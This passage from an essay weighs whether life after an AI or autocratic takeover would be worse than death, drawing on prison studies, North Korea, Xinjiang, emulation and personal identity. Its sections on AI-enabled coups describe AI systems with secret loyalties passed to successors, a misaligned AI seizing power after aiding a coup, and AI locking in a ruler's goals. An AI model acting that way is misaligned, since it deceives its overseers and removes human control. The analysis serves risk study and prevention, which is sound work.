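Whether lengthening a prison sentence makes it worse depends on what the sentence is like. Roache pointed out that many American death row prisoners appeal to have their sentences commuted to life imprisonment, which suggests that they prefer a longer punishment to a shorter one followed by death. Owen Schaefer, replying to her first post, similarly warned that life extension might benefit the people it was supposed to punish. Luke Davies disagreed in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, arguing that a sentence lasting many times the normal human lifespan would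 make life no longer worth living, even in a decent prison. He also thought that speeding up a prisoner's mind could amount to psychological torture, since the outside world would seem almost to stand still and leave them alone with their thoughts.

Sandberg replied that people adapt better than we expect and are good at finding hope in small things. Davies agreed that this was an empirical question and said he would change his mind if he was wrong about how prisoners would react. There is no evidence about how people react to sentences of several centuries, so it is unclear whether life extension would make survival better or worse for someone in a decent prison.

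### Does suffering add up over time?

Multiplying the weight of one year by the number of years assumes that every year is equally bad, which may be wrong.

An argument that sometimes appears in online discussions about AI takes the assumption much further by treating long torture as a series of very short moments. Imagine a wonderful life that lasts 10,000 years and includes a tenth of a second of torture. Almost everyone would prefer this to dying, so enough happiness can seemingly make up for a tenth of a second of torture. An hour contains 36,000 such moments. If 36,000 times as much happiness would make up for an hour, then a long enough good life could outweigh even years of torture.

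This works only if each moment is just as bad whatever comes before and after it, an assumption philosophers call separability across time. But someone who is in pain for only a tenth of a second barely has time to notice it. Someone an hour into torture remembers what has happened and dreads what is coming, and may be terrified even when nothing hurts. After several years, she may also have given up hope.

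Some evidence suggests that giving up does lasting harm. *Trauma, cognition and chronic PTSD* (Boos, Ehlers and colleagues) compared 26 former East German political prisoners who had chronic PTSD with 26 who had been imprisoned in similar conditions but did not have it. Most of those with PTSD reported "mental defeat" in prison, while the others had kept a sense of autonomy and had not given up. The prisoners were describing the past, and people who are still unwell may remember prison differently. Even so, the study suggests that the same treatment can be much worse for someone who has lost hope, as a person with no prospect of release might.

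A defender of the argument can reply that dread and despair are also made up of bad moments, which count toward the total like any others. That may be right, but it undermines the original example. If moments in the middle of long torture are worse than isolated ones, we can't infer from our willingness to accept an isolated moment how much happiness would make up for the rest. Counting suffering in proportion to its length is still a reasonable starting point, but the weight for each year has to reflect what long suffering is like. That weight could fall over time if the victim adapts, or rise if she despairs.

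### Copies of living people

A brain emulation might not be the person whose brain was scanned. Roache notes that scanning might transfer someone onto a computer, merely copy them, or kill them if it destroys the brain. She doubts that philosophers will ever resolve this well enough for courts to use uploading as a punishment, but a vengeful autocrat might not care whether it is resolved. Emulations might also have no experiences at all, in which case they could not suffer.

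Suppose that emulations are conscious, and that a ruler scans a woman's brain without injuring her, sends her home and torments the emulation. She feels none of its pain. She may be horrified to learn about it, but she would be just as horrified if the ruler had lied and no emulation existed. The emulation remembers her childhood and believes it is her, but its suffering, though real, seems to be someone else's.

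The case is harder if the scan destroys her brain. If memory and character make someone the same person over time, she may have survived, and could now suffer for thousands of years. If she needs her living brain to survive, she died during the scan and the emulation is a new person. But the emulation is exactly the same whether or not the scan destroys her brain, so it would be strange if it were her only when her original body was dead. This is a reason to think either that the emulation is never her or that it continues her life even when the original survives. If it does continue her life, then before the scan she should dread what will happen to it.

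Whether an emulation continues the original person's life affects who counts as a living person. If emulations are new people, none of them counts on the narrow person-affecting view, however many the ruler creates. Redwood Research's definition of death suggests this reading, since it includes uploading someone who would object on reflection. If emulations continue the lives of people who were alive at the takeover, their suffering counts. A million emulations of one woman would then add only one person to the incidence of fates worse than death, but could add a million times as much suffering as one emulation.

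An estimate for living people should therefore give separate figures for biological people and emulations. Otherwise, the total could depend more on a guess about whether an emulation of a living person is still that person than on everything known about misaligned AIs or human autocrats.

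## Repression that cannot end

A new ruler might torture only some of the survivors and leave the rest under permanent repression, which is rule by coercion that its subjects cannot escape, change or outlast. Billions of people could live this way, so whether such a life is worse than death could matter more to the comparison than the torture does.

### Russell and Hook

In 1958 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued about nuclear weapons and Soviet power in the American magazine *The New Leader*. According to *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Hook thought Russian rule over the world would be so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to die out. Russell replied that we don't know the future, and that it may be immensely better than the past as long as people survive. His example was the Mongol emperors Genghis Khan and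 Kublai Khan, who were only a generation apart. He considered Genghis horrible and Kublai admirable.

Russell admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples that pointed the other way. He therefore relied on hope, saying that any chance of a better world depended on it, and conceded that this was not a logical argument. He made a different argument in a 1959 book quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*. He said it was hard to refute the view that having no world at all is better than having a communist one, but he thought that people who held this view should question their right to inflict death on everyone who didn't.

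Hook (1962), in *The Cold War and the West*, denied that the West had to choose between war and surrender. He argued that there would be no nuclear war if the free world was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. If war came anyway, he thought it dogmatic to predict that it would destroy all life. He also argued that surrender would not guarantee survival, because a nuclear-armed China might later turn on the Soviet Union, and the West could end up "both Red and Dead".

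Hook also thought that survival was not worth having on just any terms. Hook wrote that if fear of nuclear war justifies giving in to a tyrant, then those who died fighting Hitler could ask why anyone expected them to die fighting evils that others find tolerable. This is a good reason to think that freedom can be worth risking one's life for, but it doesn't show that living under Hitler would have been worse than death for those soldiers. Many of them fought for their families or for people they would never meet, and most soldiers think they have some chance of coming home.

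Others rejected weighing tyranny against extinction at all. *The Quick and the Dead*, an article from the same period, includes the claim that a man may choose death for himself only for the sake of other people's lives, and may never take part in the suicide of the human race. This claim is about what people may do, so someone could accept it and still think that every subject of a sufficiently cruel regime would be better off dead.

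Russell's example is less comforting for living people than for humanity. Genghis Khan died in 1227 and Kublai Khan came to power in 1260, so someone who was 30 when Genghis died would have been 63 when Kublai's reign began. On the narrow person-affecting view, a better world helps only those who live to see it. So the answer for living people depends on how bad their lives would be under the regime and whether they could expect to outlive it.

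### Life under a harsh regime

Someone who loses all political say may otherwise live much as before. In the *World Happiness Report* for 2024, people in the United Arab Emirates, who cannot vote their rulers out, rated their lives at about 6.7 out of 10, roughly the same as people in the United States. The country's wealth probably raises that score, and people there might be happier in a democracy, but it is hard to believe that most of them would be better off dead.

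Constant surveillance and fear are worse, and North Korea is probably the best modern example. OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), a report by the United Nations human rights office, draws on interviews with 314 victims and witnesses who had left the country. It describes a government that controls nearly every part of life:

- Everyone must attend weekly self-criticism sessions, whose main purposes are indoctrination and helping people watch one another.
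- People need a permit to travel between provinces, and border guards had orders to shoot on sight during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- A task force searches homes, computers and televisions for forbidden material without warning or a warrant.
- The law allows the death penalty for some offences involving foreign media. James Heenan, who heads the UN office in Seoul that monitors the country, says in UNOG's *UN Human Rights Spokesperson Elizabeth Throssell on DPRK* that there is credible evidence of executions for distributing it.

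Even so, North Koreans' lives contain more than fear. By 2022, perhaps 50% to 80% of them had a mobile phone, which they used to talk to each other, trade and play games. Many still seem to watch or listen to forbidden foreign material despite the growing danger. Scoop's *DPRK* (2025) quotes the UN human rights chief Volker Türk as saying that the interviews revealed a strong desire for change, particularly among young people. People who want their country to change can still be glad to be alive.

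Forced labour ranges from unpleasant to deadly. North Korean schools make children bring in the harvest, which Heenan says is often backbreaking and takes up much of their day. According to UNOG, the state also sends "shock brigades" to do heavy, dangerous work in mining and construction. In recent years it has put thousands of orphans and street children to work in dangerous places such as coal mines. UN News (2024) describes an earlier UN report based on 183 interviews, in which one person said that workers who missed a daily quota were beaten and had their food cut. A lifetime of hunger and beatings in a mine could make a child's life worse than death, though a few weeks of harvesting each year would not.

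Imprisonment in a political camp is the worst of these conditions. OHCHR found at least four such camps still operating, and described forced labour, starvation and summary executions in them. The state generally holds people there for life, sometimes because of what a relative did. They have little of the company, safety or comfort that helps people adapt to other hardships. If any large group of people alive today would be better off dead, it probably includes many of these prisoners.

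This evidence may make life look worse or better than it was. The interviewers wanted to know about abuses, so they had less reason to record weddings, friendships and good meals. People who escaped may also have been unhappier than their neighbours. But those who died in the camps or never got out could not give interviews.

### Frightened answers and dangerous escapes

People under a dictatorship may be afraid to say honestly how happy they are, so asking them is not a reliable way to find out whether their lives are worth living.

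Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much fear distorts survey answers. They show one group several harmless statements and ask each person how many, but not which ones, they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one expressing support for the government. If people in the second group agree with 0.6 more statements on average, about 60% of them agree with the sensitive one, and nobody has had to reveal their own view. Robinson and Tannenberg used this method in China in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019) and found that, on four measures, support for the regime appeared about 25 percentage points higher when people were asked directly than in the list experiments.

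Admitting to being lonely or bored is usually safer than criticising the government, so people may answer questions about happiness more honestly than questions about politics. This is less true in North Korea. One escapee quoted by Scoop said the crackdowns there aimed to eliminate "even the smallest signs of dissatisfaction or complaint". We could learn almost nothing from a survey in such a country in which 90% of people said they were happy.

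Some people show what they think of a regime by risking their lives to leave it. This is strong evidence that they expect a better life elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that they would be better off dead at home. Suppose a woman's future is worth *S* QALYs if she stays and *F* if she escapes, and that she has a probability *q* of dying on the way. If she cares only about her own future, escape is worth the risk when

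(1 − *q*)*F* > *S*.

If *F* is 30 and *q* is 10%, she should go if her future at home is worth less than 27 QALYs, which could be quite a good life. She should accept even a 90% chance of death if staying is worth less than 3 QALYs. Only a preference for certain death over staying clearly shows that someone values their future at home below zero.

If she also has a 20% chance of being captured and sent to a camp, where her future would be worth −20 QALYs, the attempt is worth 0.7 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 17 QALYs. She should then stay if her life at home is worth 20, although she would have gone if death had been the only danger.

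People who stay in a repressive country aren't necessarily content. OHCHR reports that far fewer people crossed North Korea's border without permission as the government strengthened it. Life there probably didn't get much better over those years, but leaving became more dangerous. People who might have risked their own lives may also have been unwilling to risk punishment for their families.

The evidence suggests that lasting repression would be worse than death for some of its subjects but probably not for most, if the ruler allowed them enough food, company and private life. This is a judgement, and it could be wrong for a regime harsher than North Korea's. Still, anyone counting survivors should not treat life under a dictatorship as automatically worse than death.

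### How dictatorships end today

A dictator's rule can end through death, a coup, a revolt or defeat in war. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by violent or irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by people around the leader removed 205 of them, or 68%, while popular uprisings removed 32 and foreign intervention removed 16.

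A dictatorship can survive the removal or death of its dictator. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that succession was a weak point of totalitarian regimes, because the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao abandoned much of what their predecessors had done. In North Korea, however, power has passed from father to son twice without ending the repression. According to the UN human rights office (OHCHR), people who later escaped remembered feeling hopeful when Kim Jong Un took over in December 2011, but purges began in 2013, and by the end of the 2010s the government's control was the most absolute in decades.

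Foreign rivals can also help end a repressive regime without invading it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that other countries conquered Nazi Germany, whereas the Soviet Union fell partly because it was visibly competing with countries that ran things differently and eventually outperformed it.

### How AI could keep a ruler in power

All of these endings depend on a dictator needing other people, or on there being someone outside his control. Advanced AI could change both.

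Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, explains how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country. The paper concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. It describes three dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state might insist that military AI obey his orders, and rivalry with another country might lead the army to deploy it before anyone had settled what it should do when those orders were illegal.
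- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its systems train their successors to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. Each generation could pass this on to the next until the army bought it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might be the only people able to use the most capable AI. They could use it to hack an army's robots or quickly build an army of their own.

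A plotter would not need to control every weapon to seize a country. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. If the country was far ahead of all others in AI, its new ruler might then be able to take over the rest of the world, which would make the coup a human takeover.

The same loyal AI could protect the ruler afterwards. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and generals sometimes try to take power themselves, but machines built to obey one person would do neither. The ruler could also replace the allies who had helped him win with AI, leaving nobody close enough to stage the kind of coup that removed most of the dictators in Svolik's count.

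A revolt would also be much harder. Strikes hurt a government that needs workers, but one that runs its farms, factories and power stations with AI can ignore them. It could also watch everyone all the time, using AI censors that would not tire or take bribes. In North Korea, people caught with forbidden media used to be able to bribe their way out of trouble, but enforcement has recently become stricter, which OHCHR attributes partly to better surveillance technology.

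Hook wrote that a communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could crush resistance by threatening to destroy any community that sheltered members of the underground unless it handed them over. Their neighbours would then beg them to surrender. An autocrat with total surveillance could find them without threatening anyone else.

The ruler's death might not end the repression either. He might use life extension to postpone it, or leave AI in charge with instructions to pursue his aims. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI able to do everything humans can do would make it possible to preserve a detailed record of someone's goals and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years or longer. Human heirs can forget a founder's goals or disagree with them, but AI systems could keep exact copies of the record,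 check them against each other and repair any that had changed. On questions the founder had never considered, they might consult a detailed model of his mind.

Finally, Hadshar points out that a world ruler would have no foreign rivals to invade the regime or outperform it by governing better. She also worries that several powerful groups could divide the world between them and have AI enforce the deal forever, although she says it isn't clear that this will be technologically possible.

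A misaligned AI that had taken over would start with most of these advantages. It would have no human generals who might overthrow it, would not age, and would not need its subjects' work once it had enough machines.

### Reasons to doubt that it would last

None of this has ever happened, and each step could fail. The technology may not work as planned. An autocrat may also be wrong to think his AI is loyal. Forethought notes that a secretly misaligned AI might help carry out a coup and then seize power for itself. That would end the autocrat's rule, but his subjects might be no better off.

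Rivals could also survive or reappear. If a small group took over together, its members might fall out, and each might have some AI of their own. A country or company that the ruler had failed to disarm might catch up. Caplan thought the risk depended heavily on the number of independent countries. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He made these personal guesses years before modern AI, but they suggest that even someone worried about totalitarianism can think a world government would probably not lead to lasting totalitarianism.

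The ruler might also change his mind. Loyal AI would make this easier, because he could free everyone with a single order and no secret police chief would object. He might fear his subjects less once they could no longer threaten him, or he might lose interest in them. But he might already have ordered the AI to ignore any later change of heart.

Aims can also drift without anyone deciding to change them. Exact copies prevent a text from changing, but somebody still has to interpret it. An AI applying a dead founder's wishes to a society he never imagined might gradually arrive at policies he would have hated. Consulting a model of the founder, as Finnveden and his colleagues propose, would reduce this problem, but the model might also change its views as it learned more.

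These are good reasons to doubt that a regime would last for a million years, but much weaker reasons to think that anyone alive at the takeover would see it end. A regime that lasts for 80 years outlasts nearly everyone who was an adult when it began, and North Korea has lasted for 78 years without advanced AI.

Preventing the coup may therefore be easier than waiting for its effects to wear off. Forethought recommends checking AI systems for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and making sure no single person can command enough of it to seize power. It thinks these measures could make the risk very low. Hadshar adds that a measure that restrains one group may strengthen another. For example, checking for secret loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but it would also stop the company from secretly giving itself a way to disable its AI if a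 president misused it.

### What remains of Russell's argument

Suppose someone has 40 years left to live. Each year is worth 0.7 QALYs if the regime has ended and either −0.2 or 0.2 if it has not. The regime has the same chance of ending at the close of each year. These invented numbers illustrate how much Russell's hope is worth to different people.

| Yearly chance that the regime ends | Average years under it, out of 40 | Value of the future at −0.2 a year | Value of the future at 0.2 a year |
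|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.4 | +12.3 QALYs | +19.3 QALYs |
| 2% | 27.7 | +3.1 QALYs | +14.1 QALYs |
| 1% | 33.1 | −1.8 QALYs | +11.4 QALYs |
| 0% | 40 | −8 QALYs | +8 QALYs |

For someone whose life under the regime is slightly below the zero point, Russell is right if the regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, but wrong if the chance is 1% or less. Someone whose life is slightly above the zero point doesn't need his argument, because they are better off alive even if the regime never falls, though they would be much better off if it did.

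Life extension would make it far more important whether a regime is permanent or only stable. If the person at −0.2 could live for another 1,000 years, a 1% yearly chance of collapse would mean an average of about 100 bad years followed by 900 good ones. That future would be worth about 610 QALYs. With no chance of collapse, the same 1,000 years would be worth −200. But a ruler who controlled the treatment could decide who lived long enough to see the regime collapse.

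The table leaves out how hopelessness affects people living under the regime. Losing hope seems to have lastingly harmed some of the East German prisoners, and someone who knows that the regime will never end may find each year harder to bear than someone who expects it to fall. Permanence could therefore push a life from just above the zero point to below it. But people may also adapt, as many locked-in patients do, and come to care more about their friends and families than about who governs them.

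People can also hope for a better life without hoping that the regime will end, because a regime can become kinder to some of its subjects without losing any power. Former North Korean detainees told OHCHR that guards had become slightly less violent, and there are some reports that the state has shortened camp sentences and released prisoners' children and grandchildren. Food and healthcare in detention did not improve, and the government became harsher in many other ways over the same period. Still, kinder treatment might be enough to make some subjects' lives worth living.

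Russell's other argument applies even to a tyranny that never ends. If most people under a permanent dictatorship would rather live, someone who thinks extinction would be better has no obvious right to choose it for them. But the people in the camps have not agreed to their fate either, and that fate is no better because other people are glad to be alive.

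## Forced changes to the mind

A ruler who can keep people obedient forever might also want them to like obeying. Coerced modification means changing a person's desires, beliefs, memories or moods without their informed consent. It includes guards putting an antidepressant in a prisoner's food, but not giving the same drug to a depressed patient who understands what it does and freely agrees to take it.

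Some methods reach much deeper into the mind than others, and the deepest do not exist yet.

| Method | What it can change | Does it exist in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and propaganda | Opinions and public behaviour | Yes |
| Indoctrination in detention | Public behaviour and, for some people, beliefs and self-image | Yes |
| Drugs and brain stimulation | Mood, alertness and impulsiveness | Yes, but they cannot install a chosen belief |
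| Direct rewriting | Particular desires, beliefs or memories | Not in humans |

### Persuasion by AI

Propaganda becomes a forced change to the mind when people cannot avoid it or check it against anything else. AI could make propaganda more effective by arguing with each person individually.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems and humans tried to change people's minds by text. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the researchers had paid the debaters to prepare. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

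The AI seems to have won by making more claims. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a human's. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, which would help a ruler willing to lie.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an older model, remained after one month.

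AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

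This is far from controlling a mind. Someone who moves from 20 to 33 on a 100-point scale still opposes the policy, and views on British policy are probably much easier to change than hatred of a government that has killed one's relatives. But the participants could hear other opinions as soon as they closed the chat window. A ruler could make people talk to an AI every day, censor everything else and punish them for disagreeing. Nobody has measured what years of this would do, though the fading of the effect suggests that the ruler would at least have to continue the conversations.

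### Thought reform in China

In the early 1950s, China's new Communist government tried to remake the beliefs of prisoners, students and intellectuals. It called the programme thought reform, and an American journalist popularised the word "brainwashing" for it. People had to confess and renounce their past "evil", then learn to see themselves and the world as the Communists did.

*Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) describes how 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people experienced thought reform. Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed them in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, after they left China, and followed up with many of the Westerners later. He rejected the popular idea that brainwashing was an irresistible way to control someone's mind. He considered only one of the 25 Westerners, a Jesuit priest, a truly successful convert. Three or four years after their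 release, most of the Westerners were much more hostile to communism than they had been before prison.

Lifton nevertheless found that they were grappling with ideas, fear and guilt that the programme had implanted, and he thought nobody who had been through it in prison ever completely shook off its view of the world. Some also said it had made them more confident and more sensitive to other people's feelings, which Lifton compared to the wellbeing people sometimes feel after surviving other severe stress.

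These results may understate how strong indoctrination would be under a permanent regime. The Westerners had gone home to people who did not share the beliefs taught in the prison, and someone who is never released can't do that. The Chinese interviews are even weaker evidence of how often the programme worked, because all the interviewees had chosen to live as refugees. Lifton called them thought reform failures. Anyone who had come to accept the programme's beliefs would probably have stayed in China.

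We also cannot count successes from what people said in public. Thousands of Chinese intellectuals denounced their former views in newspapers and at meetings, but they were under enormous pressure to do so, and some may have believed very little of what they said.

### The camps in Xinjiang

China has more recently tried something similar in Xinjiang, a north-western region where it has detained Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities. The government says the facilities were vocational training centres meant to prevent terrorism and extremism. But *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) reports that the state has also said their purpose was to "wash brains" and "cleanse hearts".

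For its assessment of Xinjiang, OHCHR (2022) interviewed 26 former detainees, most of whom had spent between two and 18 months in the centres. None were free to leave, and nobody told them on arrival how long they would have to stay. They described political teaching and self-criticism. Two-thirds reported treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment, either in the centres or before they got there. The office concluded that the detentions might constitute crimes against humanity. China's UN mission rejected the report, saying it relied on "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces", according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*.

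The government has never published the number of people it held, and outside estimates vary:

- Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) gives an estimate of one million Uyghurs in the camps.
- The researcher Adrian Zenz put the number of Uyghurs and other minorities at up to 1.8 million in a paper reported in Radio Free Asia's *Expert Says 1.8 Million Uyghurs, Muslim Minorities Held in Xinjiang's Internment Camps*.
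- Police files that a hacker later gave Zenz indicate that between 12.3% and 12.7% of adults from ethnic minorities in one county were in camps, detention centres or prisons in 2018.

The county figure is the best supported, but other counties may have differed. OHCHR could not confirm any total, though it concluded that the centres had held a substantial proportion of these minorities. A million is therefore a reasonable rough figure, and it includes many people held for months rather than years.

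China says it closed the centres in 2019. Human Rights Watch agrees that some appear to have closed, but says hundreds of thousands of people from these minorities are still in prison.

Outsiders do not know how many detainees changed their beliefs. State media have shown detainees praising the centres, but former detainees told OHCHR that guards had ordered them to be positive in front of visitors. One had to say that everything was fine and that they could go home every night.

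Children might be easier to change than adults, since their beliefs are less settled and they remember less of life before the regime. Human Rights Watch cites an estimate that more than 140,000 children in southern Xinjiang were separated from their parents in 2017 and 2018, largely because the state had detained the parents. Some of the children went to state orphanages, and it is unclear what has happened to them since. After a takeover, children like these could spend almost their whole lives with beliefs that a ruler had chosen for them.

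### Drugs, brain stimulation and rewriting

Drugs can already calm people, cheer them up or make them too drowsy to resist. Doctors also treat Parkinson's disease with electrodes implanted in the brain, which have made some patients euphoric or impulsive as a side effect. A ruler could misuse these treatments to keep people docile. But no known drug or implant can make someone admire a particular leader, and sedated dissidents may still oppose the ruler.

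Direct rewriting would mean finding the parts of the brain that store a specific desire or memory and changing them. The closest anyone has come is a 2013 experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them. They gave the mice shocks somewhere else while reactivating the brain cells that stored the memory of that place. This required genetically altering the mice and putting optical fibres in their brains. A human's political loyalties are far more complicated than a mouse's fear of a place, and probably depend on much more of the brain.

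An emulation might be easier to rewrite, because a ruler could change any part of the computer model and restore an old copy if the change went wrong. He would still need to know which parts to change.

### A woman who learns to love the regime

Suppose a teacher hates the regime that imprisoned her brother. While she sleeps, the regime's doctors rewrite part of her brain. She wakes up loving the ruler and believing her brother deserved prison, and she lives happily for another 40 years. Has she survived?

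On a biological theory of personal identity, each of us is a living human animal. The same animal went to sleep and woke up, so the teacher survived. She would have survived even if the doctors had erased all her memories.

The philosopher Bernard Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970) makes it plausible that a person could survive having their memories replaced. In one of its examples, someone says he will torture you tomorrow, but promises to erase your memories first and give you someone else's. Most people would still fear the pain, which suggests that they expect to be the one who feels it.

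Psychological theories focus on memories, intentions, beliefs and character. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is how these connect a person at one time to a person at another, and that the connections can be stronger or weaker. If the doctors changed only the teacher's opinions of the ruler and of her brother's sentence, nearly all her connections to her old self would remain. She would have survived, much as people survive a religious conversion. But her loyalty might not last unless the doctors also changed her values, her love for her brother and her memories of the regime's crimes. After enough changes, her fate would be about as bad as death. Parfit thought that between these extremes there might be no definite answer to whether she was still the same person.

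McMahan combines parts of both approaches in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He thinks a person continues to exist as long as enough of their brain can go on producing consciousness, so the teacher survives. But he thinks her psychological connections to her future determine how much reason she has to care about it for her own sake. Before the operation, she therefore has less reason to care about those 40 years in this way than if her mind were going to stay intact.

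If she does survive, theories of wellbeing differ about her much as they did about Nagel's brain-injured man. A hedonist should say that her 40 happy years make her better off than if she had died. A desire theorist might say she is worse off, if her earlier desires still count and were strong enough, because she wanted the regime to fall and would have been horrified to know that she would one day teach children to love it.

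But she has lost much less than the injured man did, because she can still teach, make friends and enjoy music. An objective-list theorist might think these goods outweigh her false beliefs and loss of independence, unless the regime has also turned her into someone who betrays her friends.

If the operation killed her, her fate was as bad as death but no worse, because she wasn't there for anything that followed. The woman who woke up is then someone new, and the narrow person-affecting view doesn't count her, because she did not exist when the regime took over. It wouldn't count her even if the regime tortured her for all 40 years. That is very hard to accept because, as in Williams's example, the teacher would have every reason before the operation to dread that torture. When suffering follows a forced change, it is therefore safer to assume that the victim is still there to feel it.

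### How the teacher changes the death toll

Greenblatt would probably count the teacher as dead, because the definition of death in his notes for Redwood Research includes changes made without consent that turn someone into an extremely different person. One of his examples, which he thinks is unlikely, is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it.

His definition of extinction works the same way. If an AI rewired every human within 300 years of taking over, he would consider humanity extinct, even if eight billion people were still alive and said they were happy.

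Suppose a takeover kills two billion of the eight billion people alive. The new ruler rewrites the minds of three billion others, who are happy afterwards, and leaves the remaining three billion alone with lives worth living. In this invented example, the overall assessment depends heavily on which category the rewritten people are counted in.

| Treatment of the rewritten people | Dead | Alive and better off than dead | Alive with a fate worse than death |
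|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as dead | 5 billion | 3 billion | 0 |
| Count them as survivors and go by their happiness | 2 billion | 6 billion | 0 |
| Count them as survivors and go by their earlier desires | 2 billion | 3 billion | 3 billion |

The last row assumes that all three billion objected strongly enough to what they became. The incidence of fates worse than death is 37.5% in that row and zero in the others, although what happens to each person is the same in every row.

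It would therefore be better to list rewritten people separately and say whether they are happy or suffering, so that readers can apply their own views about identity and wellbeing.

### Contentment that a ruler has caused

People often come to accept bad circumstances without anyone directly altering their brains. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes adaptive preferences as those people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by reducing their desires to fit what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster argued that these preferences aren't autonomous, meaning roughly that they aren't really the person's own.

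Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may stop wanting what they can't have. Someone who can never have an education may stop wanting one because wanting it would only make her unhappy, and she may then honestly tell a survey that she is satisfied. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes such cases as a widely voiced reason for rejecting the view that wellbeing is just happiness. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argued that some preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She would judge a society by what its members can do and be, such as whether they can get an education.

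Adapting isn't always a sign that something has gone wrong. Many locked-in patients seem to have found new things to enjoy, and some people deliberately train themselves to want less. The teacher's case is different because the regime decided what she would be content with.

Her contentment is also weak evidence that her life is going well. Normally, we learn something when someone says she likes her life, because she would probably say otherwise if it were terrible. But if the doctors did their work thoroughly, the teacher would praise the regime whether it fed her or starved her, so we can learn almost nothing from her praise about how it treats her. A hedonist can fairly reply that this doesn't matter if she feels happy, because feeling happy makes her life good. But we would need better evidence of how she feels than her loyalty to the ruler.

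Dismissing her happiness seems disrespectful. The woman who exists now has friends and plans, and wants to go on living. Nobody chooses all the causes of their own desires, and most people would be insulted to hear that they would be better off dead because their parents raised them to want the wrong things.

This is a strong argument about how to treat her now. Suppose the regime falls and its opponents offer to restore her old mind. If she refuses and they do it anyway, they will have forced a change on her too, and by Greenblatt's definition they may have killed her. But we can't use her present wishes to judge whether the original operation was worse for her than dying, because the operation created those wishes. If we could, a ruler could make any treatment acceptable by rewriting the victims to approve of it.

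If the teacher keeps most of her memories and relationships and really is happy, she is probably better off than if she had died, even though the regime has done her a terrible wrong. But not everyone who says they are content is better off alive. A ruler could make a prisoner grateful for her punishment without making it hurt any less. The prisoner would say she was glad to be alive, but even a hedonist might think she would be better off dead.

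## How a misaligned AI could keep people alive and suffering

Most people who write about AI takeover expect a misaligned AI to kill people, not torment them. It could do so without hating anyone. An AI that covered the planet with factories and power stations might boil the oceans or destroy the plants and animals people eat, which would kill everyone. If it cared nothing for people, it would have no reason to prevent their deaths.

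An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to torment them. Keeping them alive, even as prisoners, would require food, air and shelter. People would therefore suffer for long under a misaligned AI only if it had a reason to keep them alive that didn't lead it to treat them well.

### How many people an AI might spare

One argument in online discussions of s-risks assumes that an AI's final goal is drawn at random, with simple goals more likely than complicated ones. Each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the goal's probability. If describing a goal of keeping conscious humans in misery takes at least 200 bits, its probability is at most 2<sup>−200</sup>, or less than 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>.

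The 200-bit figure is a guess, but the argument's bigger problem is its assumption that developers pick an AI's goals at random. Two hundred bits is only about 25 characters of text, so the same reasoning would make it astronomically unlikely that an AI would answer questions politely in English. Companies train AI on human writing to do tasks for humans, so an AI whose goals went wrong might still have goals about people. The argument also doesn't cover an AI that hurts people to achieve some other goal.

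Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would kill them all, but he thinks a very weak motive might save them. In his notes for Redwood Research, he guesses that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The AI would therefore lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. A commenter on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* also guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

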